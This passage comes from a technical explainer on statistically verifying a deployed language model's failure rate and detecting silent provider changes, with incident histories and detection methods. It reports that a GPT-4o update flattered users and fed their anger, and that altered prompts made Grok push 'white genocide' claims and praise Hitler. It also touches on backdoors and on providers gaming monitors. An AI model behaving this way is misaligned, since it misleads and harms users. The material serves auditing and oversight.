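However, the test requests should be spread across the same servers and times as the traffic being judged. If all the shop's customers reach the model through one European account, a test that includes American servers estimates a different failure rate. The shop should instead test through that account in many separate sessions, at the hours when its customers write.

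### Computing errors by cluster

Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for groups of related questions, allow for correlation without requiring an estimate of ρ. The same method works for bursts of calls. The tester subtracts the overall failure rate from each outcome, adds up the results within each burst, squares each burst's total, and sums the squares:

SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ_bursts ( Σ_runs in burst (Xᵢ − p̂) )² ]

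(Miller's version differs slightly, by a factor of n/(n − 1) in one term.) If failures are scattered at random, positive and negative differences within a burst mostly cancel, but if failures cluster, a few bursts have large totals and the standard error grows.

Suppose 3,000 runs in 60 bursts contain 30 failures, five in each of six bursts. The estimated failure rate is 1%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, and the clustered one gives 0.39. The 95% margin of error therefore widens from 0.36 to 0.76 points. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error.

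Treating each burst as a cluster is not enough if a faulty replica serves the shop for a whole day, because bursts from that day are then correlated. Clustering by day would be safer, but a week gives only seven clusters, too few for a reliable standard error. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) advises recording the order of the calls and any cluster or service identifiers, so the analyst can try different groupings later. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates clustered standard errors for repeated answers to the same question.

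Repeated answers also make it easy to confuse the failure rate per prompt with the failure rate per answer. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. These counts support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful response, but not a failure rate per answer, because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

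Clustered standard errors fail in the two situations that matter most to the shop, because both give a margin of error of zero. With no failures, every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard error. The standard error is also zero with only one cluster, such as a single sticky session, because the differences within it add up to zero by definition.

If no run fails, the shop can count bursts instead of runs. If bursts are independent of each other, 60 clean bursts show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.9% of bursts contain a failure. The long-run failure rate per answer must then also be below 4.9%, whatever the correlation within a burst. That bound is almost 50 times the shop's limit of 0.001. Reaching the limit without any assumption about correlation within bursts would take 2,995 independent clean bursts, and one call in each would be enough.

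## How do served models change without their users being told?

The model or the system around it may change during a test that runs for a week or more. Customers can often choose a fixed version of a model, but this usually fixes only the weights. In most of the well-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, the weights stayed the same and the fault was in the routing, the sampling code or the instructions around the model.

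### What can change behind one name

Providers often make changes without notice, to improve safety, cut costs or update their infrastructure, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Behind one model name, a provider can change:

- the weights, by training the model further or swapping in another one
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text
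- the numerical precision, for instance by quantizing the model (storing its weights in fewer bits to save money)
- the decoding code
- the safety filters, separate programs that block some requests or answers
- the routing, which decides which machine, or even which model, handles a request
- the hardware and low-level software, such as drivers and compilers

Any of these can change the failure rate on its own. Suppose the shop's model promises a refund in 0.5% of answers and a filter blocks nine in ten of those. Customers then see a failure rate of 0.05%, which is within the limit. If the provider switches the filter off, the rate rises to 0.5% even though the model's weights haven't changed.

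### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer version, while a snapshot is a nominally fixed version. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moves an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. Customers who use the alias therefore get a different model on a date they don't choose.

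A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the date from its snapshot names starting with the 4.6 generation.

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing snapshot. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to this infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. An increase in the failure rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 would put the shop's model over its limit, but few customers would notice the change.

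OpenAI also offers programmers dated snapshots, such as the version of GPT-4o that Tschisgale and Wulff tested, but in ChatGPT it updates models without changing their names. It released five major updates to GPT-4o there in the model's first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Cloud platforms add their own routing. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists several names for the model. A request to the name that starts with "global" may go to any of 33 regions, and a request from Frankfurt to the European name may go to any of six. In five regions, AWS also offers an endpoint that keeps every request in one region. A tester should prefer this endpoint if the shop's customers will also use it.

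Snapshots also expire. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail (Anthropic's *Model deprecations*). In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire both snapshots of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 70 days. AWS and Google Cloud set their own dates, and both say they will keep Claude Opus 4.7 until at least April 16, 2027, a year after its launch. DigitalOcean gives only 14 days' notice (DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*).

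These dates limit how slowly a tester can sample. If serving conditions change so slowly that only one call per hour counts as independent, 2,995 calls take 125 days, a third of the year that AWS guarantees for Opus 4.7. If a 60-day notice arrives just after the test begins, the shop has time for 1,440 hourly calls. If none of them fail, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.21%. With 14 days' notice, it has time for 336 calls, and the bound with no failures rises to 0.89%.

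### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

Three overlapping faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains. The first was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

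About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was sticky, so their next messages were likely to go there too. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform by September 16.

Anthropic doesn't say how often the misrouted answers were bad. If 10% of them had broken the shop's requirement and no other answers had, the overall failure rate would have been 0.0008 in early August, just inside the limit, and 0.016 at the peak.

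The second fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault was in the decoding code, which used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, even dropping the most likely token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, where it lasted until September 4, and rolled back the code for Opus 3 on September 12 after users reported similar symptoms.

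In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 0, losing the top token would raise the probability of the refund token from 0.6% to 4.7%. Another customer's request could therefore change the shop's answer by changing the batch size, with a far larger effect than rounding.

User complaints led Anthropic to these faults. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by the second and third faults. It denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, which Tschisgale and Wulff suggest providers may do.

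### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept this behaviour in check.

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had seen from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A test that ran all week would have sampled the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a revised prompt, and would have spanned two periods when different users had different versions.

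OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the update eventually covered all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic.

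### Grok's changed instructions

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, a change to its system prompt kept it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025)).

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI gave Grok an unauthorised instruction about a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)). Users quickly noticed, and a reporter documented the pattern the same day. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*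 reports that the person had bypassed xAI's review process and that xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

In July, a software update accidentally restored old instructions for Grok, including one not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI says it noticed the replies the morning after the update and found the responsible lines by experimenting with the prompt. It did not report what share of traffic any of the three changes affected, though a new system prompt would presumably affect every reply.

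The software developer Simon Willison found that xAI's published prompts had never included the sentence about political correctness, so reading them would not have revealed the July change. Grok's answers may also have changed for reasons other than the prompt. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 Grok no longer criticised Musk and Trump as it used to, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged.

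### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on April 7.
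- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Anthropic had meant to delete it only once.
- From April 16 to April 20, a new system prompt told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of internal tests showed no decline, but a broader set of tests later included one on which Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower.

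Anthropic had explained the first change in a message inside the product, so users could have known about it. As in 2025, Anthropic learned of the problems from user reports, and its own staff and tests initially failed to reproduce them. An unrelated change to the display had hidden the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic was affected.

Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a tester who called Opus 4.6 directly would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse answers from the same snapshot. If the shop's customers use an agent or another product built around a model, the test has to go through that product.

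### The first measurements, and an objection

Researchers had been studying this question for years before these incidents. Chauvin and colleagues recount that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the commercial machine-learning services they tested, none of which were language models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), by the same three researchers, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of answers to programming problems that could be run directly fell from 52% to 10%.

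Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that these results didn't show a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so always answering "prime" would score 100% and always answering "not prime" would score 0%. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one guess to the other. In the programming test, the June version had added formatting marks around its code, and the scorer counted these answers as failures even if the code was correct.

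Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the first test with composite numbers included, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of this fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The objection still matters for measuring ability, but statistical verification checks only whether a stated property holds. A program that runs the model's answers directly would have broken in June whatever the cause. Because the comparison used two named versions, it measured the effect of moving an alias from one version to another and did not show that OpenAI had altered a snapshot.

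### The same weights from different providers

An open-weight model can behave differently depending on which company serves it, though customers may assume it is the same everywhere. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint's answers with answers from Meta's published weights and found a different distribution at 11 endpoints. At the 5% false-alarm rate they used in their simulations, only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints would have failed the test by chance. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a completely different language model would have.

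The test can't show why an endpoint differs. Gao and colleagues mention quantization, watermarks and bugs in the decoding code as possible reasons. A different distribution also doesn't necessarily mean a higher failure rate.

The Claude faults provide a comparison for 2025, although Claude's weights are not open. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* states that snapshots with the same date are identical on all platforms. Yet the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall in its worst hour, while it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The other two faults didn't affect those platforms.

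In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight of them. They could confirm one from a public record. On January 29, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes, both at DeepSeek-V3-0324 endpoints, may have been similar swaps.

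Eight changes in 1,219 endpoint-days is about one per endpoint every five months. If changes arrive at a constant rate, a week-long test has a 4% to 5% chance of including at least one, and the 125-day test described above has a 56% chance. The endpoints were mostly cheap ones, though, and the rate may be lower for the leading companies' own snapshots.

### Four shapes of change

Let w(t) be the share of requests that get the changed version at time t. The failure rate at that time is then

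p(t) = (1 − w(t)) · p_old + w(t) · p_new

In a sudden step, w goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. In a gradual rollout, w climbs over hours or days. In a temporary fault, w rises and later returns to 0, and may never get close to 1. In a lasting mixture, such as a long A/B test, w stays between 0 and 1.

| Change | Path of w | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI's model swap, 2026 | Apparently from 0 to 1 | Sudden step |
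| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Small test group, then up to 1 over two days, then back to 0 over about a day | Mixture, then gradual rollout and gradual withdrawal |
| Grok prompts, 2025 | Presumably from 0 to 1 and back, within hours in May and July | Temporary fault |
| Claude Sonnet 4 routing, 2025 | 0.008 for 24 days, up to 0.16, then back to 0 | Temporary fault |
| Claude token corruption and top-k bug, 2025 | Unknown share for days or weeks | Temporary fault |
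| Claude Code default effort, 2026 | Up for users who kept the default, back after 34 days | Sudden step, later reversed |
| Claude Code deletion bug and prompt, 2026 | Affected sessions only for 15 days; presumably all sessions for 4 days | Temporary fault |
| Global routing on AWS | Several regions share the traffic indefinitely | Lasting mixture, if the regions' answers differ |

A tester can tell a temporary fault from a lasting change only after the fault ends. On August 31, 2025, a tester could not have told from Claude's answers whether the degradation would last another four days or another year.

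A lasting mixture of versions is harder to notice because the overall failure rate may stay constant. In an A/B test, which version is served also usually depends on the user. Suppose 5% of accounts get a version that promises refunds in 1 of 200 answers, and the others get one that does so in 1 of 2,000. The average rate is 0.0007, which meets the shop's requirement, but those 5% of accounts see five times the permitted rate. If the shop tests through one account and serves its customers through another, the two accounts may get different versions for as long as the experiment runs.

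## How many queries does it take to detect a change?

A tester can detect many changes to a model's weights with about a dozen one-token requests, but needs thousands of full answers to detect a change in the shop's refund rate. The one-token tests detect almost any difference in the model's output, whether or not it affects refunds.

Both kinds are two-sample tests. The tester collects one sample of answers before some date and another after it, then checks whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution. A false alarm means concluding that the distribution changed when it did not. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real change.

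Suppose the shop's refund rate rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500. To detect this by counting refund promises, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the shop needs roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 8,700

answers in each sample. That is almost three times the 2,995 answers in its original test. The cheaper methods avoid this cost by comparing something that varies more than refunds do.

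### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing, the method Gao and colleagues used on the Llama endpoints, compares the text of the answers. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If P and Q are the old and new distributions, the test estimates

MMD = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2·E[k(old, new)]

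where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the third is the similarity between samples. If P and Q are equal, the terms cancel.

For example, suppose answers are one token long, and the model used to output "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40%, but now outputs each 50% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.52, two new answers with probability 0.5, and an old and a new answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02.

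To judge whether an estimate is too large to be chance, the tester can use a permutation test, which means shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recomputing the estimate each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original estimate, the tester raises an alarm.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on five open-weight models that they had quantized or watermarked. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the median power was 77.4%. A kernel that counted only identical answers did worse, because small samples of long answers may contain no duplicates. The method had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

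For the commercial endpoints, they used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% and repeated each test on ten samples. They flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats raised an alarm and it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and fewer than one of those should therefore be a false alarm if the answers were independent. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded that company, and they say no provider saw the results before publication.

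The position-by-position kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it cannot distinguish a model that answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. It also squares differences in frequency, so small differences add little to the MMD. If the first token decides whether an answer promises a refund, a rise in such promises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 adds only about 0.0000045, compared with 0.02 in the "Sorry" example.

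*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares text features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary instead of using a kernel. It applies the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the distributions of these features. This method could tell language models apart, but the study generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each OpenAI model.

### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and record these log probabilities. To compare old calls with new ones, they average each token's log probability within each group, then take the mean absolute difference across tokens. They then use a permutation test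 to check whether this difference is larger than chance would produce.

One benchmark contains 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. Accuracy is measured as the probability that an altered model gets a higher test value than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 with ten calls per sample, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 with 250 (ten for each of 25 prompts). When weights were deleted at random or by size, tracking reliably detected the change even when only 1 weight in 1,024 was deleted, while Model Equality Testing did so only when half were deleted. One call an hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

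The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter (23%) returned. Anthropic doesn't offer them for Claude. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They had no independent record to check these against. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. None of the 37 was at OpenAI, whose endpoints were monitored for a combined 6.9 years. If changes arrive at a constant rate, this is evidence at 95% confidence that an OpenAI endpoint changes less than once every 2.3 years on average, counting only changes large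 enough to trigger the alarm.

The alarm rule was much less sensitive than the benchmark test. It required an average difference above 1.0, meaning a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. The difference also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. So the monitoring could easily have missed the tiny changes that the method detected in the benchmark.

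### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues remove the need for log probabilities. Their method, Border Input Tracking, uses prompts called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then almost always picks one of the two tokens.

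Let vᵢ be the rate at which token i's logit moves as the weights change in some direction, and let pᵢ be the token's probability at temperature T. The signal-to-noise ratio of the change is given by

SNR² = (1/T²) · [Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the logit movements, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit moves by the same amount, the bracket is zero, because the softmax ignores a shift common to all tokens. With only two tokens, the formula becomes

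SNR² = p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)² / T²

Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes and independent answers, the power of the best possible test depends only on ε√n·SNR, where ε is the size of the change and n is the number of calls. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power needs n ≈ 10.8/(ε·SNR)². For a change that moves the gap between the two logits by 0.01, this gives:

| Temperature | Calls if the tokens are tied | Calls if their logits differ by 0.1 |
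|---|---|---|
| 1 | 433,000 | 434,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 5,500 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 238,000 |

Low temperature helps only if the tester can find ties between logits. At an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 as the temperature T goes to zero, while 1/T² grows without limit, so the signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity. If the logits differ by any gap Δ, p(1 − p) shrinks like exp(−Δ/T), faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero.

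Exact ties would almost never occur if logits had unlimited precision. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to rounding and to variation in the serving system. At exactly T = 0, software that always takes the top token makes no random choice, even in a tie, so the variation between answers must come from the serving state unless the provider replaces zero with a small positive temperature.

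### The two stages, and what they cost

The first stage searches for border inputs. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. If a prompt has two equally likely first output tokens, three calls have a 75% chance of producing both. The tester then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to get a reference sample.

In the second stage, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the results with the reference. The basic algorithm raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not the other. That rule is unusable with three calls per input, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three calls return the same token 25% of the time. Over five independent inputs, the false-alarm rate would be 76%.

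In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation distance between the old and new samples over the five prompts. For two equally likely tokens, the expected distance is 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if the model now always outputs one of them.

The claimed thirtyfold saving comes from tests on altered versions of nine open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. Border Input Tracking reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly tests. The closest method that also uses only text, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67. There is no such saving over log-probability tracking, which costs about the same per call and needs fewer calls.

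Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 cheap commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints. With 2,000 prompts and some extra spending on models that reason before answering, they found at least one on 78% of endpoints and the five that the method uses on 69%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see its first token.

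Whether a tester can find border inputs also depends on the provider. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, the researchers found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. Several newer Claude models reject requests for temperature zero, so a tester can't run the method on them as designed.

### Could a change in load look like a new model?

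Batch effects swap tokens when two logits are nearly tied. In BF16, rounding can shift the gap between two logits by 0.0625, about six times the 0.01 change in the table above. A test sensitive enough to detect a 0.01 shift caused by new weights will also detect a larger shift caused by a different batch size.

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a border input 70% of the time when the server is quiet and 30% when it is busy. If the tester makes 50 reference calls on a quiet night and 50 new ones at a busy noon, the expected numbers of "Yes" answers are 35 and 15. This difference is four standard errors, so an ordinary test would almost certainly report a change even though the weights are the same.

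Chauvin and colleagues included serving noise in both benchmarks. For log-probability tracking, they mixed 16 test prompts with 48 random prompts from real conversations and shuffled them, so that the traffic batched with each call varied. They used similar traffic for Border Input Tracking. But the traffic had the same pattern before and after each simulated change, and they report no test in which only the load changed. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to a server whose load varies at random around a steady average. Their theory also assumes independent answers, "for analytical tractability".

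In the live monitoring, the researchers compared log probabilities between neighbouring 24-hour windows, so each sample covered a full daily cycle of traffic. For border inputs, they queried once every 24 hours and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Under this rule, 45 of the 53 monitored endpoints showed no change in 23 days, so ordinary variation in load did not trigger many alarms. A lasting rise in traffic could still have caused some of the other eight changes.

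Model Equality Testing is less vulnerable to rounding errors because it samples at temperature 1, where they barely change the probabilities. It misses small changes in the weights for the same reason. At any temperature, making the method more sensitive to small logit shifts from new weights also makes it more sensitive to the same shifts from rounding.

A better control is to measure normal variation first, by collecting reference samples in several sessions at different hours and comparing them with each other. In the permutation test, the tester should shuffle whole sessions instead of single answers, because answers from one session may share a serving state. With seven sessions before the suspected change and seven after it, there are 3,432 ways to divide the sessions into two groups of seven, which is enough for a test at the 5% level.

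### Checking every day

Monitoring a model with an independent daily test that has a 5% false-alarm rate gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Requiring stronger evidence each day would reduce that risk but delay the detection of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models (2026)* describes this trade-off as the central problem of online monitoring.

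Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a sequential test that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% however often the tester looks. A scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example. For each new prompt, the tester scores an answer from the old model, b, and one from the current model, b′. A running total W, called the wealth, starts at 1, and each pair of scores updates it:

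W_new = W_old · [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network that the tester trains, using only earlier pairs, to tell old scores from new ones. The tester keeps its output between −1/2 and 1/2. The tolerance ε is the largest change the tester will ignore, where the size of a change is the largest expected difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any such network could achieve.

If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the expected value of the bracket is at most 1 + ε. This never exceeds exp(ε), so the wealth W does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester raises an alarm when W reaches 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, even if the tester checks W after every answer.

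The shop scores an answer 1 if it promises a refund and 0 otherwise. Suppose ε = 0 and the shop fixes φ at −0.3 for an answer that promises a refund and 0.3 for one that doesn't. The wealth then grows by a factor of 1.6 when only the current model promises a refund, shrinks to 0.4 times its value when only the old model does, and otherwise stays the same. If the rate of refund promises has risen from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, the wealth takes about 6,200 pairs on average to reach 20. The shop also has to keep enough old answers to compare against, since the old model may no longer be available.

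Richter and colleagues detected far larger changes with fewer samples. They removed the safety training from three open-weight models and compared toxicity scores before and after. With up to 2,000 samples, they detected the change in almost 80% of trials even for the altered versions closest to the originals. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds. They needed only about 100 samples to compare two models' translations.

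The tolerance can also absorb some serving noise. If no serving state shifts the scores by more than ε, the expected wealth still cannot grow, even if one state persists for hours. This condition is weaker than requiring independent answers. However, the tolerance must be small enough for the property being tested. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between one model's toxicity scores under two sets of sampling parameters. The shop's whole rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 would fall within that tolerance.

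### What does it mean if there is no alarm?

A test that raises no alarm can rule out only changes that it had a good chance of detecting. For any test, the chance of detecting a change exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most n·d, where n is the number of new answers and d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a single answer. This holds even if the tester knows the old distribution exactly.

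Suppose a change turns 0.15% of the answers to the shop's prompt from clean into refund promises and affects nothing else, so d = 0.0015. With 15 new answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, no test has more than a 7.25% chance of detecting the change. Detecting it with 95% probability at the same false-alarm rate would take at least 600 new answers.

Border Input Tracking can use fewer calls because a change to the weights usually alters many outputs at once, including the first token after a meaningless prompt. Some changes don't affect that token. If the provider switches off a filter that blocks most refund promises, the shop's failure rate rises tenfold but the model's reply to "x" stays the same. Changing the system prompt in one product doesn't affect the API. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours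 that appear only after a particular trigger.

A provider could also recognise one-letter test prompts and give them special treatment, or return cached results for them. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because inconsistencies elsewhere could expose the practice.

Brief or partial faults are hard to detect too. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 15 independent calls would have had an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Grok's altered prompt of May 2025 was live for only a few hours, so the requirement that a change last four days would have excluded it.

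An alarm is similarly weak evidence about the failure rate. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD of two endpoints and their difference in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.39). After an alarm, the shop should repeat the refund test on the new distribution. It still needs periodic refund tests when there is no alarm, because the monitor may miss the changes that matter most to the shop.

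### Version fields

Checking version information from the provider would take fewer queries than any statistical test. Alongside its seed setting, OpenAI introduced a response field named system_fingerprint, which holds a short code for the configuration that served the request. A customer who sends the same seed and gets a different answer can use the code to see whether a different configuration might explain it. Not every endpoint or model returns the field, so a tester has to check the responses for it.

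A new code is a good reason to retest, but an unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because it covers only what the provider includes in it. The code does not identify the other requests in the batch, and a customer can't verify that it would change with every new filter or routing rule. The model name in a response has the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4's weights did not change during the 2025 faults, so a name that identifies only the weights would have stayed the same.

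The shop should still save both fields with every answer. If the code changes halfway through a test, the shop can analyse the two halves separately. If several codes alternate, it can compare their failure rates and cluster its standard errors by code.

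## What does an error bound still mean when the model may have changed?

Suppose all 2,995 of the shop's answers are clean, but the saved response codes show that the provider changed its configuration halfway through the test. The failure rate might have been 0.0002 before the change and 0.0014 after it. The average over the test is 0.0008, so the shop's bound of 0.001 is correct, although the model its customers now use breaks the limit. (At these rates, the test has a 9% chance of finding no failures.)

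If the model changes during the test, the interval covers the average failure rate of everything the provider ran in that time, rather than that of a single model, but it gets no wider. The shop can bound this average without assuming independence or stationarity.

### The average over the test period

Hoeffding's bound, as derived earlier, needs independent runs. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality removes that condition. Let qᵢ be the probability that answer i promises a refund, given everything that happened before the server began to generate it, including the earlier answers, the load and the version in use. Let q̄ be the average of the qᵢ, and let Dᵢ = Xᵢ − qᵢ. Given that history, the expected value of Dᵢ is zero. For any s > 0,

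E[exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] = E[exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁)) · E[exp(sDₙ) | history]]

≤ exp(s²/8) · E[exp(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁))]

The first line holds because the history before run n already fixes D₁ to Dₙ₋₁, so they can stay outside the inner expectation. The second uses the same inequality as the last step of the earlier derivation, since Dₙ has mean zero and can take only two values, one unit apart. Repeating the step for every run leaves exp(ns²/8), exactly as for independent runs. Hence

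P(|p̂ − q̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

and 18,445 runs still suffice for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The observed pass rate is 1 − p̂, so it is equally close to the average conditional pass probability.

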